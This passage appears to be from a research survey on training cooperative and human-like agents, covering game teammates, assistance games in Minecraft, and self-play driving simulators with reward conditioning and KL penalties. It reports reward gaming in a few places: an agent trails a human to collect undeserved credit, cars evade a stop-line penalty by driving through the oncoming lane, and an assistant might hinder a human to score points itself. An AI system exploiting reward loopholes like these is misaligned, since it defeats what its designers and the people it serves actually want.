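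Simply adding the two rewards worked badly. The agent followed the human model around for the whole game, which helped with the human goals but greatly reduced the team's chance of winning. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the agent getting credit for results it didn't cause. For example, if a good player scores a kill unaided while an agent stands nearby, the agent gets a reward for standing there.

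Their solution is to reward only what the human gains from the agent's help. They train a network to estimate V₀(s), the amount of G_H that the human would go on to earn from situation s with the original agent as a teammate. The gain from action a is

Δ(s, a) = E[G_H | s, a] − V₀(s).

Training then subtracts the average of the positive gains in that situation from each action's gain. Suppose the human would earn 5 points with the original agent, and three equally likely actions would raise this to 8, raise it to 6 or leave it at 5. The gains are 3, 1 and 0, and the positive ones average 2. The human-goal part of the training signal is 1, −1 and −2, so it encourages only the most helpful action.

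It is unclear why this works so much better than the simple sum. Both amounts the method subtracts depend on the situation but not on the action. In this kind of training, subtracting such an amount doesn't change the average update, because it shifts the signal for every action equally. In theory, the two methods therefore have the same objective. The difference in performance could come from noise, from the training algorithm's limits on large updates, or from a filter on unhelpful actions that is mentioned in the text but missing from the main formula.

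Half the training games contained only agents, to preserve the original agent's skill. Each of the 30 players then played 20 games, some with the new agent and some with the original, without knowing which was which.

| | Top 1% players, original agent | Top 1% players, new agent | Top 30% players, original agent | Top 30% players, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
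| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in team fights | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

People achieved more of their own goals and enjoyed the game much more, but their combined win rate fell from 43% to 38%. The fall is probably real, because the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent. The human results alone could easily be chance if each column covers 150 games, which is consistent with the win percentages.

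The ratings are good evidence that people will give up some success for a more helpful teammate, especially since Gao and colleagues told participants to win as often as possible and paid them an extra $2 per win. They also told participants that the agents would help with their individual goals, which may have made the original agent more disappointing. The researchers did not test the simple sum with people because it won so rarely, so the study supports rewarding the human's goals but not the researchers' particular way of calculating the gain.

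In simulations with a larger α, the human model achieved more of its goals but won fewer games. When α was too large, the MVP score also fell. Gao and colleagues chose α = 2 as a compromise. They also tried a version that helps the human only when the agent's own estimate of the game is above a threshold, and otherwise focuses on winning. Raising the threshold led to more wins but less help for the human.

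The four goals this agent serves came from a survey of the people who later tested it. It serves the same goals for everyone rather than working out what each person wants, so a player who cared only about winning would be worse off with it.

### Assistance games

An assistance game goes further and makes the human's reward the whole objective. The human knows the reward, and the assistant has to work it out. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

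Let θ now stand for the human's goal. The human's policy π_H depends on the state and on θ. The assistant's policy π_R depends only on what has happened so far. Both players try to maximise

J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ)],

where a_H and a_R are their actions at step t and γ is the discount factor. In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the partner also has a reward that the other player can't see, but that player keeps working for the task reward. In an assistance game, both work for the hidden one.

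The assistant therefore has a reason to find out what the human wants, and to hold back when it isn't sure. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of the game Minecraft in which a person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake. If the assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is only 40% sure, placing the block loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

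There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the house and the human's next action, and plans ahead with these predictions. With a simulated human, its assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning. It also reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

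Some of that version's improvement came from changing the reward to count only the points from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a fixed model of a human, which they chose from eight candidates. The table compares four of the candidates with real people building alone. The prediction error measures how badly each model predicted people's actions.

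| Model of the human | Prediction error | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

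The human models that learned only from rewards were far too fast and predicted people badly. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other human models. The biased partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play also learn only from rewards, so they may differ from people in how efficiently they play as well as in what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with planning, using recordings of just 18 building sessions by five people.

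Sixteen people then tested the assistant. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in an order that varied between people: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

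The assistant trained to imitate the expert was a weak baseline, because it had only about nine recorded sessions of the expert to learn from, after some earlier training on simulated building. AssistanceZero could practise with its simulated human as much as it needed. The study is still good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from a person's actions. But the researchers had given each person a blueprint, so the goal was definite and did not change.

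### The score or the partner's wishes

An agent trained only on the task reward can override its partner's preferences whenever the partner is willing to give way. In Distant Tomato, the agent's reward is not reduced when a person is disappointed at giving up on tomatoes.

The agent may be unsure what its partner wants. Suppose that in the two-soup example it assigns probability q to its partner liking tomatoes. Tomato soup is then worth 12 + 10λq to the agent, compared with 20 for onion soup. At λ = 1, the agent chooses tomato soup only if q is above 0.8. At λ = 2, it does so if q is above 0.4, so it could give up 8 points to satisfy a preference that its partner probably doesn't have. A designer who raises λ should therefore also make sure that the agent is good at inferring its partner's preferences.

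Tastes and mistakes can look alike, but people can make their wishes clearer if the agent expects them to. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that, in one class of assistance games, the standard way of inferring goals can't fully distinguish between them, because some actions serve several goals equally well. For example, a person might want to build either a red tower or a blue one. Both need a green base, and there is one green block beside the red pile and another beside the blue pile. Either block would do, so an assistant that considers only the building task learns nothing from the person's choice. If the person deliberately takes the block beside the red pile, and the assistant treats the choice as a signal, it can identify the goal at once. In the games Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step.

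The drawback is that both sides have to treat the action as a signal. A person who takes a block because it is nearest would mislead the assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient ways for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal policies over repeated interactions, but it prescribes how both of them learn, and real people may learn differently.

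*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game assumes the human has a reward function. The assistant can be unsure which function it is, but not whether one exists. If a person's values can't be put on a single scale, no amount of observation will reveal the right trade-off between them. This matters little when someone is copying a blueprint, but more when they want both a high score and an enjoyable game and have never decided how much of one to give up for the other.

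A designer could combine the two uses of preference terms by giving the agent a share of its partner's hidden reward, which is known during training, while it practises with biased partners. The agent would then have a reason to learn to recognise their tastes. But the event weights in Hidden-Utility Self-Play would need changing first, because some of them reward a partner for ruining a pot or penalise it for delivering soup. An agent trained on the task reward learns to cope with such a partner, but an agent with a large enough λ would learn to help it ruin the soup. Gao and colleagues raise the same concern about harmful human goals. The designer would have to decide which of the partner's preferences the agent should serve and which it should only learn to expect.

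## Driving: random reward weights and penalties for departing from human behaviour

Driving is a larger test of preference terms than Overcooked because dozens of road users share the streets, each with their own destination and no common score. When two drivers reach a narrow gap together, both lose if they crash, but each would rather the other waited. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, therefore describe driving as a mixed-motive game, where players pursue their own goals but have to coordinate by following shared norms.

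Self-play doesn't reliably produce those norms. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. If every car runs the same policy, the other cars do it too, and nothing in training discourages it. To fix this, researchers have tried adding two things to the reward: random weights that give drivers different priorities, and a penalty for departing from a model of how people drive.

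### One policy for many kinds of driver

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called GigaFlow. The same neural network controls all the road users in each simulated world, up to 150 of them. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum, as with the event weights in Overcooked. It increases when the driver reaches goals and keeps to the middle of the lane, and decreases for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

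GigaFlow uses reward conditioning: it draws the reward weights at random for each driver and gives them to the network as an input, along with the driver's view of the road. All drivers share one network, so without this input it would have to treat a driver with a large collision penalty the same way as one with a small penalty, and training would favour whatever works best on average. Since the reward is a weighted sum, that average is the reward with every weight set to its mean, so the variety would disappear. With the weights as an input, some drivers become cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

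In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, only the biased partner sees its own reward. Likewise, a driver in GigaFlow sees nearby cars' positions and speeds but not their goals or reward weights. The main difference is that GigaFlow does not train partners and the final agent in separate stages. Every car has random weights and is both a learner and a practice partner for the others. After training, the designer chooses the driver's style by setting its weights.

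Unlike the adaptive agent in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, GigaFlow's network has no memory. It can respond to a car that is approaching fast, but its response can't depend on whether the same car ran a red light a minute ago. Because it can't learn much about any particular car, it probably has to drive in a way that is safe around most of them.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes just under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier system on each. On nuPlan, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the previous best. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

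These results don't show how much the random weights contributed, because GigaFlow also varied the maps and vehicles and trained at a very large scale. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on nuPlan for a policy trained with a single simple reward and a thousandth as many samples as GigaFlow. The total computation was similar because GigaFlow simulates faster. The paper argues that random weights may increase the number of samples needed, since the network has to learn many policies at once.

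But nuPlan is probably too easy to settle the question. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 on it, so a driver can do well without being able to handle nearby vehicles that behave unusually.

Other projects have adopted reward conditioning. The simulator in *Pictura* (2026) gives each agent its own reward weights as input while the agent learns from a driver's-eye view. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train a reward-conditioned policy on simple lists of nearby objects, then use it to teach a larger network that drives from images.

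### Do the weights change how cars drive?

As in Overcooked, random reward weights don't guarantee varied behaviour. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tested this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), using policies they trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to drive a real car.

In their version, a driver that collides loses C × (1 + 0.1v) of reward, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a careless driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.1 and a careful driver with C = 0.9 loses 1.8. Reaching the next waypoint on the route earns 0.25, so the careless driver loses less than half the reward for one waypoint, and the careful driver loses the reward for more than seven.

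The penalty for hitting the edge of the road has the same form, with its own weight. Drivers with a very low weight went off the road more often, but above about 0.25 the weight made no difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a driver has little to gain from hitting the edge, so a modest penalty is enough to prevent it. Since the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about three quarters of the drivers were equally careful about the edge. A designer who wants more drivers to be careless would need to draw more weights close to zero.

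Another weight sets a driver's preferred position in the lane, up to 0.3 metres to either side of the centre. Drivers kept close to that position, except near the right-hand limit, where there may not have been enough room.

Collisions depended on both drivers' weights. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs on the road but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the drivers had a weight below 0.1. If that figure includes the 8%, the rates compare as follows:

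| Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collisions relative to share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8.0 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |

A pair with one careless driver was thus nearly four times as likely to collide as a pair with none. Sisask and colleagues suggest that this is because one driver can't always avoid a collision without the other's help. Part of the difference may come from their simulator, where drivers with a weight of 0.5 or more leave after a collision, while the others carry on and can collide again.

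All these figures come from the last tenth of a single training run. They show that the weights affected driving among the cars that trained together, but not how those cars would behave in other traffic.

Varying the reward weights also didn't produce human rules about who goes first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car from a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter. Both cars ran the same policy, so they could settle who went first by a rule of their own, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The reward included no term for yielding at stop lines, and the researchers have not found a general way to detect whether a car has yielded.

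Adding a reward term can also fail. The cars lost reward for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so some of them learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane.

These policies also did much worse than GigaFlow on the usual benchmarks. On one set of routes in CARLA, another driving simulator, the better of the two scored 30 out of 100, compared with GigaFlow's 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had trained on far less driving, and unlike GigaFlow's, they hadn't trained on CARLA's maps. Random reward weights are not enough on their own to produce a robust driver.

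### Driving among unfamiliar cars

Distelzweig and colleagues built a benchmark, BehaviorBench, to test whether a driving planner can cope with traffic it hasn't trained with. It starts from situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. One set, Interactive1k, contains 1,000 situations with a lot of interaction, such as merges and blocked lanes, and another contains 1,000 chosen at random. In each situation, the planner controls one car and a separate model controls the traffic around it.

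The benchmark includes several kinds of traffic. Some cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car in front. Some use SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded traffic, and others replay the recordings exactly. A single reward-conditioned policy also produces aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, depending on which of three settings is used for its reward weights. The aggressive setting, for instance, has a low collision weight and a high target speed.

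The table shows how an ordinary self-play planner did on Interactive1k. Its reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Traffic around the planner | Collisions that were the planner's fault | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cars running the same policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Mixture of the three styles | 3.1% | 86.8% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 88.8% |
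| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The planner performed excellently with planners like itself and worse with all other drivers. It coped well with the aggressive drivers, probably because their reward, like its own, put little or no weight on comfort and lane position. It had much more trouble with cautious drivers, though a person might expect them to be easier to drive with.

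The collision figure for replayed recordings is partly a product of the test, because replayed cars can't brake or swerve when the planner does something unexpected. But some of those collisions were avoidable, since two rule-based planners caused collisions in fewer than 4% of the same situations. They did so partly by holding back, and reached only 12% and 21% of their goals.

Over 100 billion training steps, the planner's collision rate with IDM cars showed no steady improvement and stayed about ten times as high as its collision rate with cars running the same planner. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, made the gap larger. Training with cars that all share the same detailed preferences evidently doesn't prepare a planner for cars with different ones.

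However, the planner that failed had fixed reward weights and was never trained with the variety that GigaFlow creates, so its failure is not evidence against reward conditioning. If anything, it suggests why random weights could be useful. Distelzweig and colleagues think GigaFlow's approach narrows the gap, but they point out that it needs an enormous amount of training and that the designer still has to choose the range of weights.

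They tested their own reward-conditioned policy as the driver only among IDM cars. The aggressive setting reached the most goals and had the most collisions. The cautious setting had slightly more collisions than the normal one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic creates dangerous situations. A fairer evaluation of reward conditioning would test this policy in every kind of traffic in the table and compare it with a fixed-weight policy trained for just as long.

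Changing the conditioned policy's weights produced clearly different drivers, but they were not especially human-like. On a realism scale where real recordings score 0.80, the mixture of the three styles scored 0.67, the same as IDM. The fixed-weight policy scored 0.64, and SMART, which was trained by imitation, scored 0.74.

### Paying for departures from human behaviour

A designer can instead train a model to imitate people and penalise the agent for acting differently from it. Let τ(a | s) be the probability that the human model gives to action a in situation s. The agent then maximises

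E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − λ · E[Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ τ(· | sₜ))],

where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / τ(a | s)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the agent and the human model give every action the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The weight λ sets how much departures cost. The best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ τ(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a and continuing as well as possible, including later penalties.

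Suppose that people at a junction wait 80% of the time and go 20% of the time, and that going is worth 1 point more than waiting. The agent goes 23% of the time with λ = 5, 40% with λ = 1, and 93% with λ = 0.25. A smaller λ lets the agent depart further from human habits when doing so earns enough reward.

Expanding the logarithm splits this penalty into an entropy bonus weighted by λ and a reward of λ log τ(a | s) for each action. In Yu and colleagues' proof, the same combination makes a partner copy a fixed policy. The agent here also keeps its task reward, so it copies people only partly.

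The method became known through Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. Self-play agents developed conventions that worked poorly with people. Cornelisse and colleagues describe how researchers then added a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play, both while the agents learned and while they looked ahead to choose a move. The resulting agents coordinated better with human players. As in driving, Diplomacy players have separate goals but do better if others can predict them.

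### SPACeR

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to simulated traffic. Its human model is CAT-K, a network trained to predict the movements of all the cars in a Waymo scene. CAT-K and SPACeR's drivers choose each car's next movement from the same list of 200 short movements, so SPACeR can calculate the KL penalty directly. During training, CAT-K sees the whole scene, while each driver sees only its own surroundings and has no record of what happened earlier.

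SPACeR rewards agents for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It adds to these rewards the KL penalty and, for each action, a reward of log τ(a | s), the logarithm of the action's probability under the human model.

The next table compares the results with those of other methods. Realism measures how closely the simulated traffic matches held-out recordings. The distance is a car's average distance from its recorded path in the closest of 32 attempts.

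| Method | Realism | Distance from recorded path (metres) | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 0.710 | 12.7 | 212 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty towards a simpler human model | 0.716 | 12.3 | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 | 212 |
| SMART (imitation) | 0.720 | 1.8 | 22.5 |
| CAT-K (imitation) | 0.766 | 1.5 | 22.5 |

SPACeR's drivers were more realistic than the other self-play drivers. Compared with the imitation models, they ran almost ten times as fast and collided and left the road less often. But the realism test somewhat favours this kind of training, because CAT-K learned from the same collection of recordings the test uses. Chang and colleagues also found that acceptable driving can score poorly. In one recording, a car turned into a parking lot, and the SPACeR car got a low score for continuing straight ahead, even though it stayed on the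 road.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the KL penalty. Ordinary self-play had a realism score of 0.70 and an average distance of 14.4 metres from the recorded path. With the likelihood reward alone, realism was 0.69 and the distance was 21.1 metres. With the KL penalty alone, realism was 0.73 and the distance was 4.1 metres.

The formulas suggest why. Rewarding a policy with log τ but no entropy bonus gives it no incentive to keep the variety in human driving, and Chang and colleagues saw that variety decline in training. The KL penalty includes an entropy bonus, so it rewards the policy for keeping some of that variety.

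SPACeR didn't need a very good human model. With a much smaller one that scored only 0.64 for realism, it still reached 0.73. Its drivers also learn from the consequences of their actions, so the rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road can presumably correct some of the model's mistakes.

Chang and colleagues also tested 38 planners in traffic controlled by SPACeR's drivers. The planners' scores agreed less with their scores in replayed traffic than when CAT-K controlled the traffic. The researchers see this as a sign that SPACeR's drivers react more realistically, but the evidence is weak because unrealistic traffic could also lower the agreement.

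### How much human driving does the penalty need?

CAT-K learned from the full Waymo training set, but Cornelisse and colleagues show that much less data may be enough. They trained simple imitation models on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving, then used each as the reference for self-play. The only task rewards were 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

They tested the drivers in 10,000 new scenes where all the other road users replayed recordings.

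| Human driving used | Collisions that were the agent's fault | All collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Adding a penalty for departing from human behaviour, based on thirty minutes of human driving, cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. In one example, the ordinary self-play driver squeezed through narrow gaps, while the driver trained with the penalty waited for others to pass.

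Drivers trained with the penalty left the road about twice as often as those trained without it. The simulator also took its maps, starting positions and destinations from recordings, which the 30 minutes don't include, though the driver without a penalty had the same advantage. No person drove in these tests, and a replayed driver, unlike the participants in the Overcooked studies, can't adapt to the agent or take offence at how it drives.

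Cornelisse and colleagues use KL(τ ‖ π) as the penalty, reversing SPACeR's KL(π ‖ τ). The reversed form penalises an agent for ruling out things that people do. Suppose people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. An agent that always passes on the left gets a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, under SPACeR's version. Under the reversed version, its penalty is infinite because it never passes on the right. A designer who wants the agent to keep several human conventions therefore has a reason to prefer the reversed form.

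### Hand-chosen terms or human data

Random reward weights need no recordings of people, but someone has to choose the reward terms and the range for each weight. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call GigaFlow's reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and consider the approach labour-intensive and brittle. The stop lines in Tartu support this criticism, since the reward lacked one term and had a loophole in another.

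A penalty for departing from human behaviour needs few hand-chosen reward terms, but it requires recordings of people in roughly the right situations. These recordings are easier to get for driving, where large collections already exist, than for a new game or a household robot.

| What the designer wants to represent | Random reward weights | Penalty towards a human model |
|---|---|---|
| A different trade-off, such as speed over comfort | Yes, if there is a term for it | Only as part of the mixture in the data |
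| A rare or extreme taste | Yes | Poorly |
| A convention, such as who goes first | Only if someone writes a term for it | Yes, if the recordings show it |
| Harmless habits | Rarely | Yes |
| Costly mistakes | Poorly | In weakened form |

The last two rows follow from the formula for the best policy. If two actions are equally good, the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as the human model, so it keeps harmless human habits. If people make a mistake 5% of the time and it loses them 1 point, an agent with λ = 1 makes it only about 2% of the time. Fewer mistakes are desirable in the finished driver, but they also mean that a practice partner trained this way will be less error-prone than a real person.

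The penalty also tends to blend different people's styles, as imitation did with the human proxies in Overcooked. SPACeR's drivers have no memory of earlier events, so they can't pick one person's style and keep to it. Cornelisse and colleagues' data may be narrower still, because they used the path of only the data-collecting car in each scene.

Reward conditioning avoids this blending because each driver keeps its weights for a whole episode. A driver with a low collision weight stays careless, and its neighbours have to deal with that. A designer could therefore combine the two kinds of term, applying the same human penalty to all drivers so that they follow ordinary conventions, and giving each one its own reward weights. If λ were too large, the penalty would make the aggressive and cautious drivers behave alike.
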